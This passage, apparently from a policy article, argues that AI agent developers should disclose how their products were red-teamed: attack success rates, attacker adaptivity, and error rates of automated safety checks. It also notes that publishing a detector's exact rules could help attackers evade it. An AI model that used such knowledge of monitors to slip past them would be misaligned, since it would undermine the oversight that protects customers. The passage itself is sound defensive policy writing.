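
A developer who claims that a product is safe with fewer requests should publish the results of testing the whole product. Customers need to know which model, permissions and safeguards the test used, how many attempts the attackers had, and whether they could adapt. The results should include both the average success rate and the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded.

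Developers should also report the false-negative and false-positive rates for each automated check, as Anthropic did for auto mode, and for all the checks combined. If the product relies on confirmation requests, they should report what share of planted harmful requests users refused, not just how many requests users received.

Such evidence is expensive to collect. Anthropic told the centre that existing tests tend to examine models in isolation, and that realistic tests require custom engineering each time, which makes products hard to compare. It called for more companies to publish data on when their safeguards intervene and what users do next. A small developer might not be able to afford 30,000 attacks, but it could run 300 and report both that number and the 1% upper limit.

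NIST's request also raised the possibility that some disclosures could create new vulnerabilities. Publishing a detector's exact rules or the full list of addresses an agent may contact could help an attacker evade them. Error rates and test conditions reveal much less, and a customer could use them to estimate its own losses.
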